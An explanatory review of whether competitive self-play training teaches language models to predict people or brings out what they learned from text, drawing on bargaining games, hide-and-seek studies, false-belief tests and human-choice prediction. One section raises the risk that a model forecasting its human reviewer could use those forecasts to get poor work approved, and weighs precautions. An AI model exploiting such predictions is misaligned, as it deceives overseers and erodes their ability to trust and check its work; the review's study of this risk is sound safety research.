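# Did competitive training teach a language model about people, or bring out what it had learned from text?

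## The question and the competing explanations

A large language model is a program that predicts text, and developers build it in stages. In pretraining, the long first stage, they train the program on an enormous body of writing, most of it by people, adjusting its internal numbers until it predicts each next word well from the words before it. The result is called a base model. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide to language models for researchers, shows a base model treating an instruction as text to complete, because pretraining trained it only to predict text. Later training makes the model useful. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train it on example instructions paired with good responses. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model makes its own attempts, which are scored, and training makes the high-scoring kind more likely.

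In competitive RL, the model's score depends on doing better than another player. In self-play, that player is a copy, or an earlier version, of the model itself. Because the copy improves whenever the model does, it never becomes easy to beat. In *SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025), one model played both sides of noughts and crosses, a tiny version of poker and a simple negotiation. The winner scored 1 and the loser minus 1, and nobody had to write problems or mark answers.

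Competitive play usually rewards opponent modeling, which means inferring another player's beliefs, aims or next action from their past actions. In *Beyond Successful Play*, Xie, Zhao and Wilson (2026) describe one round of a hide-and-seek game as a chain in which the model forecasts the opponent's next move from past rounds, chooses the best reply, acts and receives a payoff. They warn that a good payoff does not show that the model made the forecast and worked out the reply, since a model can win by exploiting how often an opponent repeats a move.

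Suppose a model predicts its overseers (the people who review, grade or approve its work) better after competitive training. The competition may have taught it something about how other agents behave. Or the model may have already learned this in pretraining, from novels, arguments, code reviews and letters of complaint, and the competition only got the model to use it.

### A bargainer and a reviewer

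An invented example helps separate these possibilities. A developer trains a model to sell things in bargaining games. Each game has a buyer with a secret highest price, say $60, and a seller with a secret lowest price, say $40. Any deal between the two figures suits both sides, but neither knows the other's figure. The seller earns the difference between the agreed price and its own minimum, so a seller that works out the buyer's limit can hold out for $58. After many thousands of games, the developer stops the bargaining, shows the model a piece of its own work, and asks for the probability that a particular human reviewer will approve it. The model's forecasts have improved, even though it was never rewarded for making them.

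The reviewer is fictional, but the game is close to a real one. In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026) built a bargaining game with two hidden prices and trained open models on it, though against a fixed opponent and not by self-play. *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (2026) describes a seller facing three buyers who all open at 25 to 30 per cent of the list price, whatever their budgets, so the opening bids don't reveal what each buyer can pay. In one transcript the trained seller talks to all three, two of them stay at their opening bids, and the seller sends its remaining messages to the one who keeps raising. This is a fair example of opponent modeling, but it takes very little knowledge of people.

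To say that the reviewer forecasts "improved" takes a measure, and the usual one is the Brier score. Write 1 if the reviewer approves and 0 if not, take the gap between forecast and outcome, square it, and average over cases. Lower is better. Here are three forecasts, with invented numbers:

| Piece of work | Reviewer's decision | Forecast before | Squared gap | Forecast after | Squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
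| Report | approved (1) | 0.6 | 0.16 | 0.8 | 0.04 |
| Code change | approved (1) | 0.6 | 0.16 | 0.7 | 0.09 |
| Summary | rejected (0) | 0.6 | 0.36 | 0.3 | 0.09 |
| Average | | | 0.227 | | 0.073 |

The score has a useful property. If the true chance of approval is p and the model answers f, the expected score is p(1 − f)² + (1 − p)f², which rearranges to (f − p)² + p(1 − p). The second term is out of the model's hands and the first vanishes only when f equals p, so exaggeration and hedging both cost something. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, devised the measure for weather forecasters with this in mind. (His version adds up the gaps for rain and for no rain, and so runs from 0 to 2 where the version here runs from 0 to 1.)

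In Brier's rain example, it rained on three of ten occasions, so a forecaster who could not tell one day from another would have done best by answering 0.3 every time. Similarly, a model that began by answering 0.3 for all three pieces of work would have a Brier score of 0.357, where lower is better, and could improve to 0.222 just by learning that this reviewer approves two things in three, without learning which work the reviewer likes. Jiang and Wang (2026), in *The Social World Model Evaluation Gap*, guard against this in a proposed negotiation experiment, where a forecast must beat a baseline that knows only the average acceptance rate of each move. They also separate good deals from good predictions, and on that distinction the forecasts are evidence about the reviewer but the bargainer's winnings are not. Among the 25 language-model works they audited, none scored a forecast of how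 a real person would respond to a move that the system or experimenter had chosen.

### Four ways to get a better score

One explanation is elicitation. On this account, the base model had already learned from text roughly what reviewers object to but used that knowledge inconsistently, and training made it use the knowledge reliably. Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, define elicitation as raising the probability of behaviors the model could already produce within a finite number of attempts, and they insist that a better score alone is not evidence of anything more. If elicitation explains the whole gain, the gain should spread to many tasks about people, even ones unlike bargaining, such as guessing which paragraph will confuse a reader. It should be small against an opponent that is a simple algorithm, because text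 about people doesn't help there. It should also level off with further training as the model nears the best its base model could do with many tries.

*Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) clearly shows that flattening on a toy task with digit strings. Before RL, one small model solved 75 per cent of problems in a single attempt and 89 per cent when allowed 64 attempts. RL raised these figures to 99 and 100 per cent. The single-attempt figure rose more because the 64-attempt figure had less room to rise.

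The opposite explanation is acquisition, in which bargaining gave the model an ability that its base model could not be made to show. The model might have learned to infer a hidden quantity from someone's moves. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) reports that RL can teach behaviors to which the base model gives negligible probability, provided the reward is dense and correct. A single payoff at the end of a negotiation is not very dense, so the finding shows that acquisition is possible but does not make it likely here. If the model did acquire this skill, the gain should also appear against artificial opponents. The skill should help with the reviewer mainly when the model can see the reviewer's past decisions, because it needs them to make its inferences. More training should bring more gain as long as the model can still learn from its opponents.

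There is some evidence that skills learned this way transfer poorly. *Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind* (2025) trained models by RL on questions about what characters believe. It found gains of 22 to 65 per cent over baselines on the kinds of question used in training, but its title states that the skill did not generalize. *Stratagem* (2026) describes ordinary self-play as learning heuristics specific to the game, although the paper proposes a remedy and so has a reason to present the ordinary method unfavourably. If both are right, acquisition alone is unlikely to explain a better forecast about a reviewer the model never bargained with.

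Telling acquisition from elicitation is harder than the definitions suggest. *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) trained a buyer against an artificial seller and found that, after a period of deadlock, the buyer developed persuasion that spanned several turns, without any human-labeled preference data. The game may have taught the buyer to persuade, but the underlying model's pretraining text presumably included a great deal of haggling and salesmanship. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026) notes that when a trained model shows a new behavior, it is usually unclear whether the base model lacked it, showed it only rarely, or had encountered it in the pretraining data.

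Composition is an explanation between these two. The base model gives a sensible answer when asked what this reviewer cares about, and a sensible forecast when given that answer, but it never combines the two steps on its own. Bargaining trains the habit of working out what the other party will accept before committing to anything, and the model then applies that habit using knowledge it already had from text. Performance should therefore improve on any task where somebody's reaction matters, but not on a solitary logic puzzle. Further training may have no effect for a long time and then a large one, because RL can reinforce a complete success only after one has occurred.

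Qu's experiment used a task that joined two operations, rotating a five-digit string by one place and adding three to its first digit. Three small models learned each operation separately to near-perfect accuracy, then failed every one of 150 problems that combined the two, with 64 attempts at each. After identical RL, Gemma-3-1B solved 47.6 per cent on a single attempt, while the other two still scored zero. According to its logs, Gemma-3-1B had occasionally solved 6 of the 2,000 training problems before RL, which gave RL enough correct answers to reinforce. Models that had learned only one of the operations stayed at zero throughout.

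The last explanation is a general gain that has nothing to do with people. The trained model reasons more carefully, or keeps at a problem longer, and forecasting a reviewer is one of many tasks that benefit. This is a serious possibility because self-play does produce such gains. Liu and colleagues used it to raise one base model's average over eight mathematics and knowledge tests from 34.0 to 44.5 per cent, with no training material from those subjects. They found that several patterns carried over from the games, including the calculation of expected values, which is what a probability question calls for.

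In *GameSmith*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran a control experiment that makes this explanation hard to dismiss. They trained a small base model on worked examples from a larger model. Examples of the larger model playing the three SPIRAL games raised the small model's average over 13 reasoning tests from 45.5 to 60.6, and examples of it solving ordinary logic and mathematics problems raised the average to 60.8. The games were therefore no better than ordinary problems for this model. When the researchers kept the game prompts and moves but removed the reasoning, the average fell to 28.8. Self-play on the three games, which followed this imitation stage, added 1.9 points. The result does not hold for every model. On one from Mistral, the ordinary problems raised the average by more than ten points and the three games did not raise it at all. None of the 13 tests concerns people, so the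 gains on them reflect more general reasoning. If the bargainer's forecasts improve no more than its algebra does, a general gain accounts for the improvement, and further training on any demanding reasoning task should help as much as more bargaining.

More than one of these explanations could apply to the same model. For example, if its Brier score improved by 0.15, two-thirds of that could come from general gain and one-third from elicitation. A useful experiment would estimate these shares.

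### Why the answer matters

A model that accurately predicts its reviewer's judgments can flag the work most likely to fail, but it could also use those predictions to get poor work approved. A developer worried about the second use could take several precautions, and which of them would help depends on which explanation is correct. The entries below follow from the definitions and are not experimental results.

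| Explanation | Filtering human material out of the pretraining text | Changing the games | Testing the base model in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elicitation | Cuts off the source | Little effect, since other training could bring out the same knowledge | Gives warning, if the test tries hard enough |
| Acquisition | Little effect | Can prevent the gain | Gives none |
| Composition | Removes one of the two ingredients | Removes the other | Gives warning only if it examines the parts separately |
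| General gain | Little effect, unless the filter damages reasoning too | Little effect while other reasoning training continues | Questions about people reveal little |

The elicitation row's condition, that the test must try hard enough, is harder to meet than it looks. Anyone who tested Gemma-3-1B on Qu's held-out problems, with 64 attempts at each, would have seen no successes and reasonably concluded that RL had nothing to amplify. An advance test of a base model's ability to predict overseers could mislead in the same way, because the rare successes might be on prompts the testers didn't try.

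### Which model counts as "before"

All of this assumes a comparison between a model before and after competitive training, but the "before" model could come from different stages of training. Few developers would start the bargaining from a base model that has had no further training. Usually the model has been through supervised fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning from human feedback. In the latter, as *From Tokens To Agents* explains, people rank several responses to the same prompt, a separate network learns to predict those rankings, and the language model learns to produce what people prefer. A checkpoint (a saved state of the model) taken after that stage has already been shaped by thousands of human approvals, which makes it about the least neutral starting point for a question about predicting approval.

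The choice of baseline can change the size of the apparent gain and even whether there is one. *Epidemiology of Large Language Models* (2025), a benchmark of what models know about statistical distributions, compared base models with their instruction-tuned versions. In every family, the tuned version did as well or better overall, and on a number of tasks its score rose from zero. An investigator who skipped the base model would have credited those abilities to whatever training came next. Outsiders cannot always avoid this mistake, because some developers withhold the base model. According to the paper, this is the case for Phi-4.

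In Liu and colleagues' results, the same self-play added 10.5 points to a base model and 2.0 to an instruction-tuned one. The contrast is only suggestive because the models came from different families, but it would fit with earlier training having already produced much of the gain.

Comparing only the finished model with its starting point can also mix together the effects of different training stages. Bergemann and colleagues fine-tuned their bargainers on example negotiations before any RL. Fine-tuning roughly doubled the share of the gains that the model captured but reduced the number of deals, while RL restored the deals but reduced the share somewhat. Xie and colleagues acknowledge a related gap in their hide-and-seek work. One of their RL runs ended with high payoffs against a simple opponent that repeats winning moves, but their archive has no matching results from before the run,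 so it is unknown how much of that success RL produced.

For the invented bargainer, then, we need to name at least three checkpoints. Suppose its Brier score over several hundred pieces of work is 0.24 as a base model, 0.16 after human feedback and 0.12 after bargaining. Human feedback and bargaining together halved the base model's error, and bargaining removed a quarter of the error that remained after human feedback. The larger reduction came from human feedback, when people told the model directly what they liked.

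## What a language model learns about people from text

Learning to predict the next word teaches a model about people because much of what people write depends on what somebody knows or wants. Suppose that in a story, a letter is in the clock but the inspector believes it is in the safe. The next sentence begins "The inspector hurried to the". A model that tracked only the letter's real position would favour "clock", and training would correct it. Over a huge body of writing, such corrections favour internal mechanisms that use a character's beliefs to predict what the character does next. A model learns about wants in the same way. If a customer's letter begins by mentioning that a parcel is three weeks late, it is more likely to end with a demand for a refund than with thanks, and a model that predicts the ending well has learned something about what customers want.

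Training on text rewards shortcuts as readily as an understanding of people. People tend to write "she thinks the shop is open" when there is some doubt about the shop, and "she knows" when there is none. A model could learn to expect a mistake after "thinks" without keeping track of anyone's beliefs. Much of the research on base models tests how much of their apparent understanding comes from such shortcuts.

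### The false-belief task

Psychologists use the false-belief task to test whether children track what other people believe. *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models* (Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn, 2026) describes the version that Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner used in the early 1980s. A boy called Maxi leaves some chocolate in a blue cupboard and goes out to play. While he is out, his mother moves it to a green one, and the child being tested has to say where Maxi will look. None of the three- to four-year-olds correctly pointed to the blue cupboard, but 57 per cent of the four- to six-year-olds and 86 per cent of the six- to nine-year-olds did.

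Several groups now test language models on 192 short passages that Sean Trott and colleagues wrote in 2023. In one, David and Marta buy wine for a party. David puts it in the garage and goes out for snacks. While he is away, Marta moves it to the fridge. David comes home wanting the wine, and the passage ends with "David thinks the wine is in the". The right continuation is "garage". In the true-belief version, David watches Marta move the wine before he leaves, so the right continuation is "fridge".

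The last sentence varies too, using "thinks" in half the passages and describing an action in the other half, as in "David goes to get the wine from the". The order of the garage and the fridge also changes, so always naming the last place mentioned doesn't help a model. The 192 passages consist of twelve stories in sixteen versions each.

Researchers take the probability the model gives to each of the two words, rather than asking it a question, and compute the log-odds, log₂(p(garage) / p(fridge)). In a made-up example, if "garage" gets 0.40 and "fridge" gets 0.10, the log-odds are log₂ 4 = 2. A positive value counts as correct when David has a false belief, and zero or a negative value counts as correct when he has a true one. Accuracy is the share of passages scored correct, and chance is 50 per cent.

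The score has to include both versions of the story, because a model that always answered "garage" would get every false-belief passage right and every true-belief passage wrong without tracking anyone's beliefs. In *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026) report that people were 82.7 per cent accurate, based on 613 participants who each read one passage.

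A reviewer can be in David's position. Suppose the invented bargainer corrected an error in its report at noon, but the reviewer had read that morning's draft. Whether the reviewer objects depends on the morning draft, not the corrected report.

### Size, text and a late arrival

Rivière, Jones and Trott gave the 192 passages to checkpoints from two families of open models, OLMo 2 and Pythia, to see when this ability appears (*Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models*, 2026). The developers of both families publish checkpoints from the middle of pretraining as well as the finished models. The Pythia models have between 14 million and 12 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) and were trained on about 299 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). The OLMo 2 models have 1, 7 and 13 billion parameters and were trained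 on between 3.9 and 5 trillion tokens.

The models needed both size and a large amount of text to rise above chance. Every Pythia model stayed around chance, including the one with 12 billion parameters, which is nearly as large as the biggest OLMo 2 model but saw about a seventeenth as much text. The smallest OLMo 2 model didn't improve either, despite training on 4 trillion tokens. Only the OLMo 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters rose above chance, towards the end of the first and longest stage of pretraining. The two families were also trained on different mixtures of text, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of the amount. However, successive checkpoints of a single OLMo 2 model show the same dependence on the amount of text.

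The 13-billion-parameter model suddenly got worse on true-belief passages with "thinks" at about the point where it improved on false-belief passages without "thinks". A drift towards answering with the object's starting place would produce both changes, so some of the late rise may come from a new bias.

Averaged over all the pretraining checkpoints, this model got 67.5 per cent of the false-belief passages right when they ended with "thinks" and 29.5 per cent when they did not. By the last checkpoint, its accuracy on the passages without "thinks" had risen to just above chance. Rivière and colleagues consider those passages the most informative, because the model has to work out from the story alone that David is mistaken.

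Kouwenhoven and colleagues ran a parallel study of OLMo 2 with the same passages and added a 32-billion-parameter model. These are the percentages they found at the end of pretraining. The last column is the plain average of the other four.

| OLMo 2 model | False belief, "thinks" | False belief, action only | True belief, "thinks" | True belief, action only | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 29 | 25 | 75 | 77 | 52 |
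| 7 billion | 56 | 4 | 69 | 100 | 57 |
| 13 billion | 94 | 54 | 19 | 90 | 64 |
| 32 billion | 98 | 83 | 35 | 75 | 73 |

Without "thinks", the 7-billion model named the wine's present location almost every time, whatever David had seen. With "thinks", the 13-billion model usually named the old location, whatever David had seen. Its 94 per cent on false beliefs with "thinks" would have looked very impressive to a developer who ran only that test. The best evidence that a model tracked David's beliefs is in the bottom row, where the 32-billion model got 83 and 75 per cent on passages without "thinks".

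A search of OLMo's published training data found none of the test passages, so the model had not memorized the answers. It could still have learned the general plot, in which one person moves an object while another is out of the room. That plot is very common in writing about psychology.

They also compared belief tracking with grammar. OLMo 2 scored above 80 per cent on a broad grammar test after 0.05 per cent of its training tokens and first beat chance on false beliefs after 12.5 per cent. Grammar clearly came first, but the size of the gap is unclear. The paper describes it as a factor of about 25, but the two percentages differ by a factor of 250, and the token counts in its appendix, 25 billion and 300 billion, differ by a factor of 12. The false-belief score fluctuated after it first passed chance, which may be why this study dates the ability earlier than Rivière and colleagues do.

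### The word "thinks", and Marta

People share some of the bias that comes with "thinks". Trott and colleagues tested 41 open models and found that people, too, were more likely to assume David was mistaken when the sentence said "thinks". The size of this effect in people fell at the 49th percentile of the models. What David had seen affected people far more than it affected any of the models. Only 14 of the 41 models responded reliably to it, and their accuracy averaged 56.4 per cent across all 41, with the best reaching 74.5. So models seem to learn from text to respond to "thinks" about as strongly as people do, but to track what someone knows less well than people do.

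When a model predicts a reviewer, matching the answers people give matters more than getting the right answer. The best model's log-odds accounted for 26 per cent of the variation in people's answers from passage to passage.

Kouwenhoven and colleagues tested the verb's influence directly in a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model that had been through later training. They measured how the model's internal activity differed between passages with "thinks" and matching passages without it, then added that difference to its activity while it read passages without the word. Accuracy rose on false beliefs and fell on true ones, as if the word had been there.

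The result that most undermines the idea that these models understand the scene came when Rivière and colleagues replaced David with Marta in the final sentence. Marta moved the wine herself, so she always knows that it is in the fridge. When the sentence said "Marta thinks", the 13-billion-parameter model gave more probability to the garage. It also leaned towards the garage in stories where David had missed the move, although that doesn't change what Marta knows. The only other model with this pattern of errors was the 14-million-parameter Pythia, which is about a thousand times smaller.

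They then asked plain questions about the scene, using 768 further passages. The 13-billion-parameter model could report where the object was at the start and at the end, and who had moved it. It learned to do this earlier than it learned to handle false beliefs, and did it better. It could not report who had put the object in its original place. It favoured Marta there too, and rewording the questions did not help. So the model could often predict that David would look in the garage, but could not identify him as the person who had put the wine there.

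This matters in an office, where a model usually has to keep track of more than one person. If a reviewer hasn't seen the noon correction but the colleague who asked for it has, a model with this weakness may predict that both will raise the same objection.

### Later training helps without any opponent

OLMo 2's developers also publish checkpoints from after pretraining, including from supervised fine-tuning and direct preference optimization. The second of these stages raises the probability of responses that judges preferred over the ones they rejected. Neither stage involves an opponent. Rivière and colleagues found that the 13-billion-parameter model improved markedly over these stages on false-belief passages without "thinks", while its accuracy on passages with "thinks" hardly changed. Its largest gain therefore came in the hardest condition, which most people would take as a sign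 of better social understanding.

Not every kind of later training produces this gain. Kouwenhoven and colleagues tested 17 models from six families and found that ordinary instruction training partly repaired the weakness on those same passages. Training for step-by-step reasoning made it worse and also lowered accuracy on true beliefs. In OLMo 2, later training clearly worsened the 32-billion-parameter model's performance on true beliefs.

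If the bargainer gets better at tracking beliefs after competitive training, we learn very little about competition, because supervised fine-tuning also produces that kind of improvement. Training could have brought out an ability the model had learned from text, since the 13-billion-parameter base model already got about half of the hard passages right. But those passages have two possible answers, so guessing would also get about half of them right.

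### What passing the task would prove

Researchers have long disputed what the false-belief task measures, even in children. Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025), in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, trace much of the disagreement about models to whether success means matching people's answers or reaching them by the same kind of computation. They compare the task with the mirror test, in which an animal with a red dot on its forehead shows that it recognizes itself by touching its own head. An engineer could program a robot to raise its arm whenever its camera registers a red dot. The robot would pass, but that wouldn't show that it recognizes itself.

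According to Hu and colleagues, most of the positive evidence about language models concerns whether their answers match people's. One well-known study found that GPT-4 solved 75 per cent of its false-belief tasks, about the level of a six-year-old. Most of the negative evidence comes from models failing when familiar stories are changed in small ways that would not trouble a person. Hu and colleagues also warn that an elaborately altered story may test general reasoning more than mind-reading, so a failure can be as hard to interpret as a success.

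If the reviewer behaves like the reviewers in the training text, a developer doesn't need to care which computation the model uses, because a good forecast requires only matching answers. The computation matters in unusual cases, because a model that relies on a familiar plot has no basis for a forecast when the plot changes. Competitive training probably produces unusual cases, since no ordinary text describes this model's own work in front of this reviewer.

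The evidence from the three studies of the wine passages is also narrow. All three use the same 192 items, and two share three authors. They test open models of at most 70 billion parameters, and Trott and colleagues expect that the strongest closed models might do better. The weaknesses above may not hold for the largest models.

### Predicting what real people choose

Predicting a reviewer means predicting a person's choice, rather than finding the right answer to a question about a story. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026), in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, tested models on human choices at a much larger scale. They collected transcripts of psychology experiments from 208,021 participants, with almost 26 million responses. In one experiment, people see strings such as "seaplane" and "bunkpunk" and press one key if the word exists and another if it doesn't.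 The model reads the transcript and assigns a probability to the key the person pressed. Its score is the negative logarithm of that probability, averaged over responses. Like the Brier score, it is lower for better forecasts and rewards honest probabilities.

Base models did better than the assistants developers had built from them in almost every direct comparison. The differences are small, with an average loss of 0.11 standard deviations for instruction-tuned models and 0.14 for reasoning models, but the loss seems to be growing. In the Qwen family it rose from 0.02 in the second generation to 0.16 in version 3.5, even while the base models kept improving. The authors considered whether the assistants were simply more decisive, which would worsen this score without changing which answer came first. However, accuracy also fell, which greater decisiveness alone would not cause.

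This complicates the choice of a "before" model. In the invented example, the forecasts improved with human feedback and again with bargaining. With a real model, later training might have made predictions about people worse, and competition might then restore some of the lost accuracy. That recovery would look like a new skill if the model were compared only with the checkpoint just before the bargaining.

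Learning what people like is also different from learning how they behave. *Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?* (2026) reports that training on human preferences does not by itself make a model's responses more like human ones, and can make them less so. But the reviewer's approval is a preference, so human feedback could still help a model predict it while making its predictions of key presses worse.

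A modest amount of training on human choices greatly improves a language model's predictions of them. In *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, Oh and Gobet (2026) fine-tuned fourteen base models of 135 million to 14 billion parameters on 10.7 million choices from 160 experiments, and tested them on participants the models had not seen. The smallest Qwen model's score fell from 0.731 to 0.528 (lower is better), which means that the typical probability it gave to the participant's actual choice (a geometric average) rose from about 48 to 59 per cent. A 14-billion-parameter model started at 0.647 and improved less, to about 0.509.

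The tuned models used what participants saw. When the researchers replaced the content of the stimuli and feedback with placeholders such as "a shape", keeping the layout and the person's past choices, the models did worse than guessing. When they removed just the instructions, the models lost only about a sixth of what they had learned.

Tuning helped much less on experiments outside the training data. On 18 such experiments, only three of the fourteen tuned models beat an untuned base model with 14 billion parameters. A large base model's general knowledge was usually more useful for predicting unfamiliar kinds of choices than a small model's practice on other experiments. This favours the view that broad skill comes from a model of people learned from text, although the untuned model was still some way from being a good forecaster.

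Wider training data seem to help with unfamiliar cases. Kolluri, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, used 2.9 million responses from 210 social science experiments. Their tuned 14-billion-parameter model came 26 per cent closer to the distribution of human answers than its base model did, in studies it had not seen. However, this result is about predicting the answers of a group, and a developer needs to predict what one reviewer will do.

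### One person at a time

Telling the model who a participant is helps very little. Binz and colleagues put each participant's age, gender, nationality, education and similar details before the transcript, in the style of an interview. The effect on individual predictions ranged from −0.02 to 0.02 standard deviations, and it stayed small even in experiments on child development, where age is known to matter.

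A record of what the person has done is more promising. *Cross-Centaur* (2026) trains a model to predict someone's behavior in one experiment from that person's transcript in another. The model's average log score was better than that of its untuned 8-billion-parameter base model by 1.254, and better than that of Centaur, an earlier 70-billion-parameter model tuned on human choices, by 0.110. Part of the gain over the base model probably came from learning the transcript format, so the smaller gain over Centaur is a fairer guide to what the new training added. Its 95 per cent interval, 0.070 to 0.170, excludes zero.

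Models can also infer facts about a person from that person's writing. *SPARC* (2026), a paper on identifying speakers from transcripts, describes work by Robin Staab and colleagues in which pretrained models inferred personal attributes from 520 real Reddit profiles. The models did not need to have memorized the profiles. They are easily misled, though. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) reports that six leading models misjudged authors' ages and were badly calibrated. The test had only three items, chosen to run against stereotype, so it shows that models can fail this way but not how often they do.

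Personality is harder to infer than age. In *Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real World Conversations?* (2025), chat models tried to predict people's answers to a ten-item personality questionnaire, and their scores were close to zero for several items. One item covers whether a person tends to find fault with others, which is what a developer would most like to know about a reviewer. A Llama model scored 0.17 on it and DeepSeek scored −0.062. The paper attributes this to people seldom using critical language unless something prompts it. A reviewer's comments might reveal more because they are mostly criticism.

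### What the bargainer could have brought from text

Before its first game, the invented bargainer would probably have had a fair general sense of what people choose and object to. It could also have followed the plain facts of an exchange, such as which version of a report is current. Both abilities would depend heavily on the size of its base model and the amount of text it was trained on, since they were weak or absent in small models and in models with little training.

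The model's grasp of who knows what would be fragile. It might predict an objection because the prompt contains the words "the reviewer thinks", or confuse what the reviewer has seen with what a colleague has seen. Anyone measuring a gain from competitive training should therefore ask the question with and without that phrase, and include cases in which the reviewer is fully informed. Otherwise they would mistake a stronger habit of predicting that the reviewer is mistaken for better understanding.

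A model's knowledge of this particular reviewer would have to come mostly from the reviewer's past decisions, because a description adds so little. *Cross-Centaur* suggests that a model can learn to use a record of past decisions, but that model was trained on human choices, and a base model may not be able to do this without such training.

None of these studies had a base model estimate the probability that a named person would approve a piece of the model's own work, or checked whether the estimate changed correctly when the work did. None gave a base model a reviewer's earlier verdicts and had it predict the next one. That test would require no training, only a set of graded work and the reviewer's consent.

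## What competitive training teaches about opponents

The invented bargainer starts its games with whatever it learned about people from text. Its score depends on what the buyer does, so it should score higher if it anticipates the buyer. Training on the score may therefore teach the model to anticipate buyers, but that depends on how the reward affects its forecasts and on who plays the buyer.

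### From a win to a forecast

Xie and colleagues use a very simple hide-and-seek game. In each of 50 rounds, two players choose between two places at the same time. The seeker gains a point when the choices match and loses one when they differ, and the hider's scoring is the reverse.

In every round, an ideal player would use both players' past choices and results to estimate the probability that the opponent will pick, say, the attic rather than the shed. To maximize its expected payoff, a seeker would then choose the more likely place, and a hider would choose the other.

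Reinforcement learning can improve the model's forecasts even if nobody grades them. Suppose the model writes out its reasoning before each choice, and in one match it writes that its opponent moves after every loss, so the opponent is more likely to be hiding in the attic. If the model wins, training raises the probability of everything it wrote during the match, including that sentence, and if it loses, training lowers that probability. Good forecasts come before wins slightly more often than bad ones do, so over many matches training makes them more probable.

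If the reward comes only at the end of the match, it is a weak signal about any one forecast. When the other 49 rounds are coin flips, calling one round correctly instead of wrongly raises the chance of winning the match by about 11 percentage points. Every forecast in the match also gets the same credit or blame, whether or not it was good.

Liu and colleagues rewarded only the final result, and their training was unstable until they added a correction. Some of their games favour one seat, such as the first player in noughts and crosses, so they kept a running average of the reward for each seat in each game and subtracted it before updating the model. If the first player averages +0.4, a win in that seat counts as 0.6 and a loss as −1.4. Without this correction, the model's written reasoning shrank from about 2,000 characters to almost nothing, and it gave only its moves. So a win-or-lose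 reward doesn't guarantee that a model keeps writing the reasoning in which a forecast would appear.

### Winning without a forecast

One of the opponents in the hide-and-seek study follows a rule called win-stay, lose-shift, which means it repeats its choice after a win and switches after a loss. If a seeker looks in the shed, a hider following this rule will be in the attic next round, because it either lost in the shed and moves or won in the attic and stays. A seeker that alternates between the two places will therefore win every round after the first against an opponent that follows the rule strictly, and so will a hider that alternates. Neither player needs to predict the opponent's next move or look at its previous ones.

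High scores against this opponent are therefore weak evidence of opponent modeling. In one test by Xie and colleagues, Qwen2.5-72B, an open model with 72 billion parameters and no training on the game, scored 48 points in each of 20 matches against it, winning 49 rounds and losing one each time.

A player can improve against a cleverer opponent by becoming harder to predict. Someone who picks a place by flipping a coin scores zero on average against any opponent. A player who is losing because the opponent has spotted a habit can get back to zero by dropping the habit, also without predicting what the opponent will do.

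Even a player that forecasts its opponent's choice needs only a crude forecast. If the opponent will choose the attic with probability 0.9, a seeker who forecasts 0.55 and one who forecasts 0.95 both go to the attic and earn the same, but their Brier scores would be very different. By the formula given earlier, the forecast of 0.55 has an expected score of 0.2125, while a perfect forecast would score 0.09. Because both seekers earn the same, training on this game's payoff cannot favor the more accurate forecast.

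Bargaining can penalize a seller for misjudging how likely a buyer is to accept a price, because the profit varies with the price, while hide-and-seek penalizes only a wrong guess about which place is likelier. Suppose a seller whose minimum is $40 faces a buyer who would accept $52 with probability 0.9 and $58 with probability 0.5. Asking for $52 earns 12 × 0.9 = $10.80 on average, and asking for $58 earns 18 × 0.5 = $9. A seller that overestimates the chance at $58 as 0.65 expects to earn $11.70 and asks for $58, the less profitable price. But if all the buyers in training behave much alike, a seller can also do well by learning one good price and asking for it every time.

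### Opponents whose beliefs are known

Payoff alone can't show whether a model made a forecast, so Xie and colleagues used opponents whose reasoning they could inspect. Some are simple, such as the win-stay, lose-shift player. Others are programs that hold explicit beliefs. The most basic program estimates how often the other player picks each place. A first-order program assumes that the other player is estimating its choices in the same way, and a second-order program reasons one level further. In every round, the researchers know the true probability of the program's next move and what the program expects the model to do, so they can score payoff, forecast and belief separately.

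Before training on the game, Qwen2.5-7B lost an average of 13.5 points per match as seeker and 14.4 as hider against the second-order program. The researchers then fine-tuned it on 9,600 recorded decisions, each labeled with the best reply to what the opponent did. Its payoffs rose to +2.3 as seeker and −1.2 as hider. These gains are large, but the final payoffs are about what choosing at random would earn. The model may have learned to anticipate the program, or it may just have stopped being predictable.

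The model's forecasts suggest that it had not learned much about anticipating opponents. The researchers tested a version trained to write out the opponent's strategy and next move before its own move, and measured the squared gap between its forecast and the true probability. Training reduced the average gap from 0.168 to 0.131, but answering 0.5 every time would have given a gap of 0.052. The test used only six short histories, and the researchers took each forecast from the model's confidence in its next word, which may exaggerate the errors.

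The RL run mentioned earlier started from that fine-tuned version. Nearly half of the reward came from correctly naming the opponent's next move. Nearly all of the rest came from choosing the right reply and playing it, and the model could earn that part only if its prediction was right. Winning earned no reward. The run was therefore closer to direct training in opponent prediction than most competitive training. The table shows the average points per match after different amounts of RL.

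| Opponent | Model's role | 100 updates | 300 updates | 600 updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win-stay, lose-shift | Seeker | +29.6 | +34.8 | +38.3 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | Hider | +25.1 | +30.0 | +33.4 |
| Second-order program | Seeker | −1.8 | −0.7 | +1.0 |
| Second-order program | Hider | −2.8 | +1.2 | +0.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | Seeker | −14.1 | −10.2 | −8.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | Hider | −7.3 | −10.1 | −17.5 |

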